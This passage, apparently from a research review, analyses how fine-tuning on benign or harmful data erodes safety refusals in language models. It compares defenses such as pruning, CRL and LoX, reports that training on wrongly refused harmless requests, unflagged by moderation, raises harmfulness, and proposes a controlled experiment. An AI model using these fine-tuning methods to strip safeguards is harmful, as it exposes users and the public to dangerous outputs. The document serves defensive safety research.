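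| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.204 ± 0.016 | 0.083 ± 0.032 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.224 ± 0.026 | 0.153 ± 0.042 | 32% |

The result is convincing for Llama and the smaller Qwen model, but for the larger Qwen model the gap is only about 1.4 times the combined error. Fine-tuning on harmful examples, by contrast, largely restored the pruned models' ability to write harmful answers.

The harmful training may have been stronger than the benign training. Another possible explanation is that harmful examples contain the kind of text a pruned model has trouble writing, so training on them can teach the model to write it again, while Dolly contains very little such text. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by weakening the harmful run until both kinds of data do equal damage to the unpruned model. If harmful data restores a missing ability, pruning should still work less well against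 it than against Dolly.

### Learning to answer wrongly refused requests

*Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026) argues for a shared mechanism. Wang and colleagues observe that harmful fine-tuning trains a model to answer requests it used to refuse. Benign data can do the same, because safety-trained models also refuse some harmless requests. They asked when learning to answer these harmless requests makes a model answer harmful ones too.

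They fine-tuned models on harmless requests that the models tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. A moderation model flagged none of the examples. After this fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses to one set of harmful requests had a mean harmfulness of 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.13 after fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca data and 4.64 after fine-tuning on explicitly harmful data. The model's refusal rate on ordinary requests hardly changed, rising from 3.0% to 3.5%.

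Carry-over required the model to change its behavior a lot. Wang and colleagues compared equal amounts of training on four datasets. The datasets had the same answers but differed in how likely the model was to refuse their requests before training.

| Requests refused before fine-tuning | Harmfulness after fine-tuning (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

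It also required that the training requests have no shortcut, a superficial feature that let the model learn to answer them without becoming less likely to refuse in general. In one comparison, the model initially refused similar shares of the requests in two datasets (94% and 91%), but after fine-tuning, the ASR on harmful requests was 5% for the dataset with a shortcut and 69% for the one without. Across nine datasets, the initial refusal rate hardly predicted the final ASR (rank correlation 0.10). Each result comes from a single training run, so only the large differences are informative.

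The four matched datasets seem to cause the same kind of erosion in different amounts. The shortcut result shows that we can't calculate the amount from the training data alone, because two datasets that go against a model's refusals equally often can do very different amounts of damage. A fair comparison of benign and harmful data therefore has to match them by how much safety an undefended model loses, rather than by the number of examples.

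It's less clear how much of the erosion from ordinary data this mechanism explains. Before fine-tuning, the model refused only 2% of the requests in the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues selected, but fine-tuning on those examples still raised mean harmfulness to 1.59. Something else may have caused that rise, or the model may have come close to refusing many of the requests it answered, which a count of refusals wouldn't show.

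Wang and colleagues also compared the weight changes from different datasets after 25 training steps. On one type of weight matrix, the change from their data had a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the change from ordinary Alpaca data, but only 0.14 and 0.30 with the changes from two harmful datasets. In the 5% of weights where their data and ordinary data differed most, their data was only slightly closer to the harmful datasets than ordinary data was (0.13 against 0.04, and 0.23 against 0.20). But the changes from the two harmful datasets had a similarity of only 0.26 with each other, slightly less than the 0.29 between the changes from ordinary Alpaca data and one of them. Low similarity between weight changes is therefore poor evidence of separate mechanisms, unless the two harmful datasets also work by separate mechanisms.

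Measurements inside fine-tuned models also suggest a shared mechanism. After either kind of fine-tuning, models still distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally, and *DataShield* reports that benign fine-tuning even raised the internal score for how harmful a request is. In both cases, the model seems to stop refusing even though it still has the information that should trigger a refusal.

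### How large a difference has to be

Fraser and colleagues measured how much safety scores vary when only the random seed changes. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca, repeated every run with five seeds, and gave each model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned for four passes over the Dolly examples complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

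Resampling answers from the same model also changes its score, and Fraser and colleagues found that this variation was greater for fine-tuned models than for the originals. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports a standard deviation of up to 4.8 percentage points across five runs of a test of 100 jailbreak prompts, without retraining the model between runs.

Fraser and colleagues recommend repeated runs but don't set a cut-off, though we can estimate a rough one from their data. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a range of nine points suggests a standard deviation of about four. The table shows how large a difference must be for chance to produce it less than 5% of the time.

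| Claim | One run per condition | Five runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| One model is safer than another after the same fine-tuning | 11 points | 5 points |
| A defense lowers the ASR more on one kind of data than on the other | 16 points | 7 points |

The second claim needs a larger difference because it compares four fine-tuned models, each with its own random variation. These figures come from the most variable case Fraser and colleagues found, so they are too strict for some settings, especially when scores are close to zero, but they are far too lenient for others, such as the identity-shifting runs with LoX.

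By this standard, many of the contrasts are too small to count. CRL's advantage on benign data was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the spread between seeds in Fraser and colleagues' experiments. LoX's 48-point advantage over safety examples on explicitly harmful data is probably real, but the safety examples' advantage of five points on Alpaca and seven on Dolly may not be. RepNoise's extra erosion on Alpaca was 0.31 on a scale that spans four points, about 8% of the range, and could also be due to chance.

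### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would test the same defenses, with fixed settings, against benign and harmful data that damage an undefended model's safety equally. The defenses should act on different things, and a reasonable set would be Booster, CRL, LoX, pruning and mixed-in safety examples. Every run should use the same number of safety examples.

It is hard to weaken the harmful data without changing anything else. Shorter training or a lower learning rate would add a second difference between the two conditions. Researchers could instead dilute the harmful examples with harmless requests paired with the model's own answers, since Fraser and colleagues found that such answers do little damage. They could dilute Alpaca in the same way. Every run would then have the same number of examples, steps and learning rate, and only the share of harmful or Alpaca examples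 would vary. Four mixtures that bring the undefended model to an ASR of roughly 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% would stay away from both ends of the scale. Floor and ceiling effects there can create false dissociations, as Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014) warn in *State-Trace Analysis*.

With a standard deviation of four points, five seeds per condition would usually be enough to detect a 10-point difference in how much a defense helps on the two kinds of data. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 20 seeds. Testing five defenses and an undefended model on both kinds of data, at four doses with five seeds each, would take 240 fine-tuning runs. That is far fewer than the 6,720 in TamperBench, which has 40 trials for each combination of 21 models and eight fine-tuning attacks.

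The results can be read using state-trace analysis, a method from psychology. It plots each dataset and dose as a point, with the undefended model's harmfulness on the horizontal axis and the defended model's on the vertical axis. If benign and harmful data differ only in how strongly they erode safety, all the points will fall on a single rising curve, whatever its shape. If the harmful points lie clearly above the benign ones at the same undefended score, the defense is weaker against harmful data for some reason other than the strength of the erosion. In *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, Jarvis, Keage and colleagues (2023) replotted two influential studies this way. Both studies had reported dissociations between understanding other people's thoughts and understanding their feelings, but their group averages were consistent with a single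 curve.

Two separate curves would still not prove that there are two mechanisms. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, prove that such plots can show how many quantities vary, but not how many systems produce the results. Yeates and colleagues trained a small neural network on two kinds of sequence. Changing only its learning rate, from 0.15 to 0.4, produced two separate curves, even though it was a single system throughout. This is another reason to keep the learning rate the same for benign and harmful data.

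A third dataset could help identify the extra difference. Wang and colleagues' dataset of wrongly refused requests trains a model to stop refusing, as harmful data does, but contains no harmful answers. Researchers could match it to Alpaca and the harmful data by the damage it does to an undefended model. If a defense works well on Alpaca but fails equally on the other two, the likely reason is that both train the model directly against its refusals. If the defense fails only on the explicitly harmful data, the harmful answers are the more likely cause, as the pruning results suggest.
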